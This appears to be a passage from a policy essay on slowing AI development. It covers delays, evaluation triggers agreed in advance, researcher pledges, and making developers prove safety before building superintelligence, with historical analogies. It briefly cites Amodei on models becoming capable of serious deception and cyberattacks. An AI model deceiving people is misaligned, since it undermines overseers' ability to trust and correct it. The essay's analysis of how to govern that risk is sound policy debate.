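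Much of the recent debate on AI is about buying time in this sense. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. In September 2026 he argued that the situation was "totally different", and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their systems safer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a much longer delay proposed by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, which would put off superintelligence until 2040.

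The condition in Amodei's argument matters because a delay that produces no new knowledge only postpones the same decision, and in the example the government would have wasted its 0.3. The harm from delay is also permanent even when the measure is temporary, because a patient who dies waiting for a treatment gains nothing when research resumes. A country that slows while another does not may lose influence over how the technology develops. And an officially reversible measure may be hard to lift once a regulator or a company has an interest in keeping it. The Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem by setting review dates from the beginning.

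### Triggers agreed in advance

Experts who disagree today may still agree on what evidence would change their minds. A government can write down that evidence and commit to act if it appears. During the swine flu programme, Alexander asked his colleagues what new evidence would lead them to stop. They had no agreed answer, so the programme continued for months even though there was no second outbreak. Neustadt later recommended that officials ask what new facts would make them reverse a decision.

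Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-wide body that would test the most advanced AI models before release. According to Business Standard, the body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if risks became severe. For test results to trigger a slowdown, the body would have to say beforehand which results indicate severe risk and what each developer must then do.

The signal must also come early enough to act on. Suppose a dangerous capability doubles every four months and it takes a year to confirm a test result, agree on it and respond. The capability will have grown eightfold in that time, so the body must set the trigger at one-eighth of the level it wants to avoid. When the capability reaches the trigger, sceptics will correctly say that nothing dangerous has happened. Tests can also fail just when people need them, as METR's trial of programmers did. Some disasters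 may give no warning, in which case a trigger that hasn't been reached would falsely reassure people.

A trigger for action can depend on how many people commit to it instead of on evidence. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that individual researchers pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months, but only once enough of their peers at all the leading companies have signed. This condition removes one reason not to sign, the fear of sacrificing a career while everyone else carries on. The proposal is partly inspired by the halt to work on mirror life, but that field had few researchers and no product to sell. AI companies have large sums at stake and could replace some of the researchers who stopped. The people most willing to sign may also be those who already do the least to advance capabilities.

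### Shifting the burden of proof

The remaining approach is to change what happens while experts disagree. Usually a project goes ahead unless someone shows that it is dangerous. A government can instead block the project until its owners show that it is safe, as most countries do with new medicines.

The night before Challenger's last flight shows how much the default can matter. Price recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected. One asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Nobody at that meeting could have proved that the seals would fail. If NASA had instead required proof that they would hold, the same uncertainty would have kept the Shuttle on the ground for a few more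 days.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement that applies this reversal to superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes it as a call to prohibit the technology until certain conditions are met. The conditions are "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under this rule, disagreement among scientists is a reason to stop, whereas in most disputes about risk it is a reason to carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty with a similar default, which would halt dangerous advances but keep access to current AI applications.

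Reversing the burden of proof also gives developers more reason to share evidence. Anthropic lost little by withholding data from METR's report. If it needed outside scientists to agree that its next system was safe, the missing data would count against it.

But the required proof may be impossible to supply. Engineers cannot show by testing that software will fail less than once in a billion hours, and a superintelligent system would be harder to test than an aircraft. A small minority could keep the prohibition in force for ever if "consensus" means that nearly every expert must agree, but if it means a bare majority, developers could proceed while 49% of experts expected a catastrophe. The short statement doesn't say which experts count or how many must agree. That made it easier to sign, but it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever writes the law. A strict rule would also have to be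 enforced in every country able to build such a system, and it would delay any good the system might do.

The mirror-life warning kept these burdens small by targeting only one product, a self-replicating mirror organism, and leaving research on mirror molecules free. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that the bill would ban superintelligence and halt all "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. How burdensome the halt would be depends largely on how Congress defines "advanced" and how long the new body takes to write its rules.
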